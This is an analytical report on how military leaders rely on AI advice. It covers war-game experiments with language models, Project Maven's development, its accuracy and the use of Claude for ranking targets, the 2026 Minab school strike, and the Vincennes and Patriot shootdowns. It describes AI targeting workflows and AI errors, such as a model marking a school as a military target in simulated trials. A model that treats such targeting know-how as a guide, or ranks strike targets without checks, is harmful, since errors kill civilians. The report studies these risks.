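Most of these tasks have a right answer, but the military dilemmas in the field study *Robots in the moral loop* don't. Participants received advice from either a robot or a person, and those advised by the robot often questioned its right to an opinion. One wrote that it "does not know moral correctness", and another called it useful for intelligence but not for advice. The participants seem to have arrived unprompted at something close to Goldfarb and Lindsay's division between prediction and judgement. However, these are their own accounts of their reasoning, and people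 don't always know what swayed them.

Strategy combines both problems, because leaders must predict an enemy's reaction and decide what they are willing to risk. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a war game about a fictional crisis between the US and China, and had language models play the same game. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but differed on particular actions and were sometimes more aggressive. When the models simulated a discussion among advisers, the advisers agreed with one another far too easily.

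The models were GPT-3.5 and members of the GPT-4 family, several generations behind those of late 2026, so their particular errors are a poor guide to what a current model would do. The experts also didn't receive the models' advice, so the game can't show whether they would have followed it into a more aggressive move, which is what matters most for reliance. Even where the models chose as the experts did, their advice wasn't necessarily good, since nobody knows which choices would have ended the crisis well.

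### Generals with something to lose

None of these experiments set out to test how a serving general or minister uses AI advice in a real decision. Horowitz and Kahn say that aircraft identification is a job for fairly junior personnel, not for people in the White House. That is a good defence of their sample, but it also limits how far the result generalises.

Real stakes could make leaders rely on a machine's advice more or less. Fear of killing civilians may make them more cautious about it, as seems to have happened in the Israeli experiments. Fear of blame may make them more willing to follow it. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine because it spreads the responsibility if things go wrong. Participants in a 12-minute survey have no career to protect, so neither fear affects them much.

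Leaders also seldom use AI without staff, who may catch its errors or drop the options it ranks low before the leader sees them. The experiments mostly record what people do with advice they receive, not how they are affected by options they never hear about. Kahn and colleagues note that their experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, such as failing to notice a threat because no alarm sounded.

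Armed forces could study much of this in peacetime, during the large exercises that senior officers already command from real headquarters with their own staffs. Organisers could give some headquarters a planning tool with known faults, record each commander's preference before and after seeing its advice, and make the results count towards the commander's reputation. Putting reputations at stake would make the experiment worth running, but volunteers would be hard to find.

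## AI targeting and language models in recent operations

Commanders already use AI to choose targets in real wars, where mistakes kill people and there is no control group. The best-documented case is Project Maven, the American programme that produced the Maven Smart System. Much of what is known about it comes from a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The programme's budget is secret, and reporters have been unable for years to get its documents under freedom-of-information law, as Kraus (2026) explains in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*.

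### From drone video to the war with Iran

Project Maven began in April 2017 because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. To win approval, its founders paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, which was enough to impress the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work. By December the team had algorithms running at a base in Somalia.

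The special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that it judged each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered on and off. The team then sent somebody who understood drone analysis to work alongside the users. Together they decided details such as whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. During one raid the algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom the analysts had missed, and some doubters began to change their minds.

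Google, an early supplier, let its contract lapse after its employees protested in 2018. Palantir then built the platform that became the Maven Smart System. From 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tried it in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers found targets, took them through the approval process and eventually fired live rounds at practice targets. Developers revised the software every 90 days.

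Maven's best-known figure comes from these exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise. The paper is about how the Army built Maven and leaves out operational details, so it is hard to tell whether the small cell matched the large one in speed, accuracy or both. Twenty years of improvements in communications may also explain part of the reduction in staff, and practice targets don't try to deceive the targeting cell. Even so, the reduction would still be large if it were several times smaller than reported.

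Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. If 20 people divided that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per target.

Maven's first big wartime test came in 2022, when the corps used it to find Russian targets for Ukraine. The Americans called them "points of interest", to avoid implying that they were fighting Russia themselves. They gave Ukraine 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. According to Kraus, one officer described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Maven then spread through the American services. NATO acquired its own version in 2025 and has used it in an exercise to automate the opposing force's responses, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*.

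In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By the White House's count, they struck more than 13,000 in 38 days, as Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the first day's total ten times what was possible before Maven. Manson cautions that the number "doesn't have to be because of AI". It also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range, and staffs usually prepare the first day's targets before a war begins.

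The total doesn't prove that the checks were hasty either. If each of 1,000 targets took one analyst an hour to review, 125 analysts could review them all in one eight-hour shift. Investigators would need to know how long people spent on each target, which a count of strikes doesn't show.

### From a detection to a strike

Suppose a drone films a missile launcher beside a road. In the versions of Maven that officials have demonstrated, the work goes roughly like this:

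| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Puts drone video, radar and other data on one map | Chooses which data to display |
| Detect | Draws a yellow box around the launcher | Confirms or rejects the label |
| Nominate | Moves the detection into a list of possible targets | Selects it with a few clicks |
| Match | Ranks aircraft and weapons by time, distance and fuel | Picks one |
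| Approve | Sends the request up the chain of command | Authorises or refuses the strike |
| Assess | Shows video of the result and stores damage reports | Judges whether to strike again |

Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into Maven in 2024. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Much of the time Maven saves therefore comes from joining databases, which doesn't require AI.

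A commander still makes the final decision to strike. But Manson found that the officers developing Maven had counted six points in the decision process where people took part. With Maven, computers replaced people at three of these points and left a person only supervising at another. Her reporting on this dates from 2023 and 2024, and the division of labour may have changed since. After Stanley showed the system in public in March 2026, a former senior defence official complained in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) that viewers would wrongly conclude that AI was running the war.

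Final approval gives a commander less control than it may appear to. She can reject a launcher proposed as a target, but she can't choose a better target that the software failed to detect or an analyst discarded earlier.

### What Claude added

Computer vision can find a launcher in a photograph but can't read a report that its crew has left. From late 2024 Palantir added the ability to read text by bringing Claude, Anthropic's language model, onto classified networks. Users could question Maven in plain English and upload documents for it to analyse. A former chief technology officer for Maven told Manson that language models could also look for patterns across thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

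According to Klare, commanders could ask the system for a list of targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic's products after a dispute over limits on their use, and has turned to other suppliers.

Nobody can check a model's ranking of targets by importance against a photograph, as they can when it draws a box around a launcher. Whether a radar station matters more than a communications centre depends on what the commander is trying to achieve. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, ranking targets is therefore judgement rather than prediction, unless someone has already given the model criteria for importance.

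An anonymous official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, these gains would make targeting fifty times faster and leave very little time for thought. Suppose a target used to take 100 minutes from detection to strike, including 20 minutes of deliberation by officers. If software does the other 80 minutes of work fifty times faster, the whole process still takes nearly 22 minutes, which is less than five times faster. To be fifty times faster, the whole process, including deliberation, would have to take two minutes. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate targets (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

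### Leaders and their chatbots

A few senior officers have talked about using AI themselves. In October 2025 Major General William Taylor, then acting commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters, "Chat and I are really close lately". DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads* reports that he said he had been asking the chatbot about how people make decisions, including personal decisions that affect his organisation and its readiness. His command also regularly used AI to forecast its supply needs.

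Taylor's remark made headlines, and his office later told The Blaze that he was helping the Army explore how AI could strengthen decision-making. He may have asked a chatbot what to do in a particular case, but his words are consistent with using it to examine his own habits of thought, which would mean relying on it much less.

In March 2026, during the war, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools sifted huge amounts of data in seconds so that leaders could "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The claim about speed is easy to believe, but to show that the decisions were smarter, he would have needed to compare them with decisions made without the tools.

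Pentagon officials have boasted of using the department's chatbot service, GenAI.mil, to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Legislators rely on such reports when they vote on budgets and oversee wars, so an invented figure in one could do lasting damage.

None of these leaders described changing a decision because a model advised it. General Chris Donahue, who expanded Maven's support for Ukraine as commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, came closest to endorsing machine decisions when he told Manson that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated", referring to targeting. Manson cites a warning from the former defence secretary Jim Mattis that targeting is no substitute for strategy, and she noted in April that the US had struck thousands of targets in Iran but had not yet achieved its stated aims there.

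### What 100,000 users prove

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, said "everybody wants this" and linked the rise to the war (Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

But Maven was already growing about that fast. Palantir says the number of users had doubled every six months for more than two years. Maven had over 20,000 users in May 2025. At that rate it would have had about 50,000 by January 2026, which matches the actual number, and about 126,000 by September. The figures are rounded, but they give no sign that the war sped up adoption.

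Many of the new users had little choice about using Maven. In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make it a permanent programme by the end of September. DefenseScoop reports that the Marine Corps has required its units to use a reporting app that runs inside Maven. The head of the Army's Maven training plan said in a U.S. Army article that units were receiving the system so fast that instructors had to hurry to keep up. Some users had therefore probably barely learned the system.

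Alternatives to Maven were also disappearing. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, quotes Stanley as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. Planners who used Jigsaw could at first return to their whiteboard if it failed, but an analyst whose old software has gone will log into Maven whether she trusts it or not. War adds to the pressure to automate. Lieutenant General Conley, whose command automated its threat warnings during the Iran war, told Seck that "necessity had been the mother of invention".

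Still, some of the demand appears to be real. Probasco, a former naval officer, told DefenseScoop that Maven is growing "because people like it". But people may like it for reasons unrelated to targeting, and the total does not distinguish a logistics clerk tracking cargo from an officer choosing targets. In August, anonymous sources told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had disclosed little evidence that Maven's command functions had moved beyond fragmented deployments (*Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026).

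Usage of GenAI.mil has grown even faster, and is even harder to interpret, because someone who uses it to shorten an email counts as a user. It had 1.5 million users by the summer, after a campaign that included a Pentagon poster saying "I want YOU to use AI" (Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*). In September it had more than 2 million in a single week (Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

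### How often Maven was right

Reports of Maven's early accuracy seem to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the algorithm was about 80% accurate at identifying people, vehicles and types of building a week after its first combat trials in the Middle East. Kraus reports that more than half of its detections were wrong during its early use in Somalia.

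Both figures could be true of the same software. Suppose the footage shows 100 vehicles and the program draws 200 boxes, 80 around vehicles and 120 around rocks and shadows. It has found 80% of the vehicles, but 60% of its boxes are wrong. Accuracy also depends on conditions. Manson reports that the first models' accuracy fell below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10%.

In tests reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. CSIS writes that by all accounts the system has improved dramatically since then, but gives no newer accuracy figure. It would need one to support its claim that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour.

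A program that misses more objects than an analyst does can still be very useful. If analysts have time to watch only a tenth of the drone footage and spot 84% of the objects in it, they find about 8% of all the objects recorded. A program that processes all the footage and spots 60% finds about seven times as many. This wider coverage is a good reason to use the program to direct analysts to footage, but it does little to justify using it to choose what to strike.

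Even a correct detection can contribute to a bad strike. In October 2019, American forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat later said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but nobody established who was in it.

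Language models make a different kind of error. In November 2026 the testing company Vals reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69–72% of simulated trials (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026)). The US had bombed a school in Minab on the first day of the war, but it is unclear whether AI played any part in that strike. The result covers only one building, so it can't be used as an error rate for targets in general, and the test didn't reproduce the reviews that a target should go through in Maven. Still, it suggests that in some cases a much newer and more capable kind of AI can make a very serious mistake most of the time. It would help to know how often analysts make the same mistake given the same information.

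### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Supporters argue that better detection saves civilians, and Palantir says that Maven's technology is critical to protecting them. Shabibi looked for evidence of this in Somalia by comparing the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after, using records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. He found none. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures.

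| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher number of deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the numbers are small, with roughly 9 such strikes before and 31 after. If the true risk per strike had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four.

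The analysis can't separate the effect of AI from that of looser rules. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike wouldn't harm civilians, according to The Intercept (2020). Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) says reported strikes then increased dramatically. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. These changes could have raised civilian deaths without any AI, and the new rules were already in force for the last nine months of the "before" period.

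Shabibi acknowledges these other causes, and says it is almost impossible to establish AI's role because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. But his headline in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), could easily lead readers to think he had established that role. Operators in Somalia disconnected Maven at first, so the software may have had little effect on many of the strikes in the "after" period.

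Any claim that Maven protected civilians there has the same weakness. Maven may have prevented some deaths that looser rules would otherwise have caused, but researchers can't tell from the totals whether it did. They would need a list of the strikes that used Maven, to compare strikes made with and without it under the same rules and against similar targets.

### Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Lavender

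Ukraine's Delta system began as a volunteer project, and the defence ministry now runs it. Like Maven, it puts drone video, satellite images and soldiers' reports on a shared map. An AI tool called Avengers marks vehicles in the video. In 2024 the ministry said that Avengers found about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, though a tank that appears in several videos may be counted more than once. As with Maven, soldiers can find the map useful without trusting the AI's labels.

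Israel's Lavender system raised a harder problem because it assessed people. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli–Palestinian outlet, on his interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said Lavender scored Gaza residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, using signs such as frequent changes of phone. At its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The army approved its widespread use after officers checked a sample of several hundred and found the system about 90% accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

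If Lavender was 90% accurate across all 37,000 people it marked, it would have marked about 3,700 of them wrongly. A check of the target's sex would catch an error only when the person was a woman. It would miss a civilian man whose phone habits resembled a militant's, and spending another 20 seconds on the same check wouldn't change that.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It said it used no AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and described Lavender as "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. But in a public talk in 2023, which the Guardian later reported, an officer from Israel's signals intelligence unit had described using machine learning to find members of Hamas, though he said people made the decisions. His talk undermines the military's denial that it used such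 tools, but it doesn't show how carefully officers reviewed the results.

The two accounts of the review could both be true, since an army can require independent checks while tired officers with dozens of targets a day rush through them. The experiments by Shereshevsky and his colleagues are some evidence against the claim that officers approve anything, because Israeli personnel were more reluctant to approve strikes based on AI. But those participants weren't working through a long list of targets in the first weeks of a war. The Israeli military hasn't published records of when officers opened and approved each file, which could show how long the reviews took.

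## Investigations of fatal errors

Outsiders seldom get records of how carefully officers checked a machine's output, but official investigators sometimes do after a disaster. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser overlooked correct data from their computers and shot down an airliner. American missile crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 after accepting wrong classifications from their computers. The Pentagon hasn't published its investigation of a 2026 strike on an Iranian school, and people who know about the case disagree over whether trust in AI contributed.

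### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iranian fighter jets. Its normal route to Dubai took it towards the ship. The Vincennes shot it down seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people aboard.

The ship carried Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced air-defence system, which linked a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. The system's tapes recorded the aircraft's movements second by second. *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) compared the tapes with the crew's testimony and found that the two differed on several crucial points.

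| | What Aegis recorded at launch | What the ship reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 13,000 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder code | Mode III only | Mode III, and a Mode II code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Type of aircraft | None | F-14 fighter |

The belief that the airliner was a fighter probably began with a stray signal. Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. One operator queried the airliner with a separate device and received a military code as well as the airliner's own. He had set the device to listen at the distance of the airfield, and the setting didn't change as the airliner moved, so he may have picked up a military plane on the ground.

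He announced that the aircraft was an F-14. Another crew member then labelled its symbol "F-14" on the ship's large screens, so the screens now showed a human mistake. One officer jumped up and said it might be an airliner, and the captain, William Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. The crew had an airline schedule, but the flight was 27 minutes late.

Shortly before the ship fired, an operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. Rogers's adviser on air defence had the same information in front of him but passed on the report without checking it. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable. The large screens Rogers was watching couldn't show altitude.

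Fogarty never fully explained the reports of a descent. Medical specialists suggested that stress had led the operator to see what he expected. In *The Fog of War*, the Navy historian Cox (2018) blames a mix-up over track numbers. Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number another ship was using for it, and reassigned 4474 to an American jet that was descending far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. Fogarty's timeline partly supports this. About two minutes before launch, an operator called up track 4474, which was then 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew later gave for the airliner. If Cox is right, Aegis's measurements were correct, but its reuse of a track number helped to mislead its users.

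*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian one climbing after take-off. The inquiry supports the claim that the aircraft was climbing, but not the claim that Aegis identified it as civilian. Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III codes and sometimes followed civilian air routes, so neither the code nor the route proved that this was an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The crew therefore overlooked measurements that should have made them doubt their own identification, rather than overruling a correct one from Aegis.

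It is unclear whether an accurate altitude report would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because a climbing aircraft could still have attacked from that distance and this one hadn't answered repeated warnings.

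The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, judged the aircraft harmless from similar evidence, though it wasn't flying straight at his ship. According to Cox, he concluded that it was an airliner but didn't tell the Vincennes because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave Rogers a better picture. His confidence in Aegis would have been reasonable if the Vincennes crew had been looking at the data it displayed.

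### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, failed in nearly the opposite way during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot crews shot down an American and a British fighter in separate incidents, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. In a third incident, an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery.

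A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot had classified one of the fighters as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crews' job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, but they had no general task of shooting down aircraft. Both errors therefore made aircraft that the crews should have left alone appear to be valid targets.

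Patriot crews can identify targets themselves or let the software do it. They can also choose between approving each shot and letting the system fire unless somebody stops it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic firing the default, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. In some of the 2003 incidents, a person approved the shot, but crews had trained largely through rote drills and had learned to react quickly and trust the system. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

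A good record against missiles was a poor reason to trust the Patriot's classifications. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month and probably stopped all of them. Over the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. Those two shootdowns were still 18% of the 11 engagements, a rate that a US Army Research Laboratory report called unacceptable. When there are thousands of flights for every missile, even software that very rarely mistakes an aircraft for a missile can be wrong in a large share of its alarms.

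Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita call the crews' behaviour automation bias, which assumes that the crews could have known better. The Defense Science Board found that the transponder system meant to identify friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries also had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, the physicist Theodore Postol proposed that overlapping Patriot radars had also created false missile tracks. If so, a crew checking its screen would have seen what looked like a missile. Much of the misplaced trust was therefore the Army's, since it had chosen the settings and the training and had known about the faulty transponders.

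The Navy gave people more of the work. Aegis has similar automatic settings, but several sailors normally help identify a target, even when the software could do it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that an organisation's rules and training can lead its people to rely on a machine too much or too little, and that neither approach prevents every accident. This is plausible, but they compare only a few accidents in different wars. Part of their evidence for the Navy's caution is a training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it can't show how that crew had learned to treat Aegis.

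The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The crew of the Vincennes had plenty of control and used it to label an airliner incorrectly, which is a reason to take the displays and training as seriously as the control.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the war with Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths and a UN mission reported 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) reported that at least 165 civilians were killed, many of them children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed.

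The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian naval base. Satellite pictures show a wall between the school and the base by 2015, separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017, according to Washington Post reporting published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. The main American target database still listed the site as military.

That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late. In 2019 an analyst recorded in a digital tool that the site had changed, but the tool wasn't connected to the target database. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, says that staff reviewed the building several times without anyone correcting the entry. As in the Vincennes case, the organisation had the right information but didn't get it to the people who decided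 to fire.

Before the war, planners used the Maven Smart System to suggest and rank targets, and Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site. Staff should then have checked the site again. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who said that people would normally look over such targets in the last day or two before a strike and could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. Nobody has publicly established whether anyone asked for that comparison, and it is unclear whether Central Command used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping that procedure on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

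Three people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked because of the speed and scale of the operation. The strike came about an hour after the bombing began, so the site was almost certainly on the target list before the war. Any rush that affected its review therefore probably happened during preparations for the war, when planners were adding hundreds of other targets. A three-star commander or someone more senior usually approves such a target, but the public doesn't know who approved this one.

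### Who or what was to blame

First accounts of a disaster can be badly wrong. In 1988 Crowe wrongly told reporters that the Iranian airliner was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. After the Minab strike, President Trump suggested without evidence that Iran might have hit the school itself. Within two weeks, a preliminary Pentagon assessment found the US at fault.

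In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who compile target lists. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because an internet search or a closer look at the satellite images could have revealed the school. His argument is fair for an AI that has access to the internet and those images and is told to check them. It doesn't hold for every system, since Claude later marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in most runs of a simulated test.

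*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) recounts Bloomberg's September report on the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. Officials familiar with the findings said the investigation had identified a chain of failures, including outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. In October the retired general David Petraeus said that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision.

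These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People may have caused the wrong entry, as Albergotti's sources said, and then trusted it more because it reached them through Maven. A person's final approval doesn't rule this out, since a commander can approve a target without questioning the information behind it. But nobody outside the investigation can tell how much Maven mattered. Staff had failed to correct the entry in earlier reviews, so they might have missed the error even without Maven. One sign of overreliance would be that reviewers looked for a recent photograph less often when a target came from Maven than when a colleague proposed it.

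The speed of strikes matters even if Maven passed on the database accurately. Suppose one entry in 200 is dangerously out of date. A force that strikes 50 targets a day would hit one such site about every four days, and could stop to recheck its list after the first disaster. If it instead struck 1,000 targets on the first day, it would hit about five such sites before it had investigated any of them.

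Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Congress had created a Pentagon office to help prevent accidental strikes on civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut it back sharply before the war.

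### The response: more AI and more checking

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The command also added more public information to the process and tightened the procedures for human review of planned targets, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven still can't correct the main database by itself.

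This was a sensible use of AI. Maps and business directories give reviewers evidence from outside the military database, and software can check every target on a long list against them, which a depleted staff may not be able to do.

Analysts may become less careful with targets the software doesn't flag. Suppose a list contains ten outdated targets and reviewers working alone catch five. The new software flags eight, and analysts resolve those correctly. Even if they catch only one in ten of the outdated targets it doesn't flag, they will miss about two instead of five. But if the software flags only four, analysts who are just as lax will miss slightly more than the five they missed without it. Whether the changes made civilians safer therefore depends on how many errors the software finds and how carefully analysts check the rest. The Pentagon would need to test both, perhaps by planting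 known errors in training lists.

The response suggests that leaders saw Minab mainly as a failure of data and checking, not as a reason to stop using AI in targeting. They trusted AI enough to give it another job, but not enough to let it approve targets or rewrite the database. Their continued use of Maven is weaker evidence of trust, because many of the alternatives were no longer available.

Leaders may also have trusted Maven to deliver military victory, which it was never built to do. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". Despite the headline, the former officials O'Connor cites say that the systems largely did what their makers programmed them to do.

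### Learning only from failures

Investigators choose these cases because people died, so the cases can't show how often trust in a machine is misplaced. For Patriot, unusually, the number of flights and missile engagements is public. For Minab, nobody outside the government knows how many wrong entries reviewers caught before the first day of the war, or whether Maven helped catch them.

Hindsight also makes errors look easier to avoid. A playground in a satellite picture seems decisive to anyone who knows the building was a school, but an analyst with thousands of sites to review had no special reason to study that one. Investigators could run a fairer test by removing the names from 100 old target files, including the one for Minab, and counting how many analysts pick out the Minab file in the time they normally have.

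The military also has an interest in the result when it investigates itself. Fogarty found no negligence by Navy personnel, and the first public version of his report omitted that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters. The inquiry still led officials to promise changes to the Aegis displays and psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

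Correcting one failure can make the opposite failure more likely. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship never fired back. The US then revised its rules to stress that captains could fire before an enemy did. Just over a year later Rogers followed that principle, and Fogarty listed the memory of the Stark among the pressures on him. To find out whether crews fire too readily or too reluctantly, the Navy would also have to study the many encounters in which nobody died.

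## Policy and audit records: the institutional barriers

A barrier can make defence leaders doubt a system or stop them from using one they already trust, and most barriers can do both. Armed forces need to know which problem they face because each may need a different solution. For example, one colonel may refuse to use a fuel-planning program because nobody has tested it on winter roads. Another may trust the program completely but be unable to run it because nobody has approved it for the secret network that holds her convoy data. Winter tests might persuade the first colonel, but they wouldn't get the program onto the secret network.

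| Barrier | How it creates doubt | How it blocks a trusted system |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Nobody knows the error rate | Officials can't certify the system |
| Data | Old or wrong entries lead to bad advice | The data's owner won't share it |
| Secure computing | Users fear that it will fail when they need it | No approved machine can run the model |
| Staff | Users don't know the system's limits | Nobody can install or maintain it |
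| Legal accountability | No one has vouched for the advice | An officer fears blame for following it |
| Suppliers | The maker may change the model | The maker or the government ends the contract |

The evidence comes mainly from policy documents, which show what leaders wanted when they signed them, and from audits, which examine what people actually did, but usually some time afterwards.

### Human judgement on paper

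The best-known American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers of these weapons to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Pentagon kept this wording when it revised the directive in 2023. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase has been central to the American position in UN talks on autonomous weapons.

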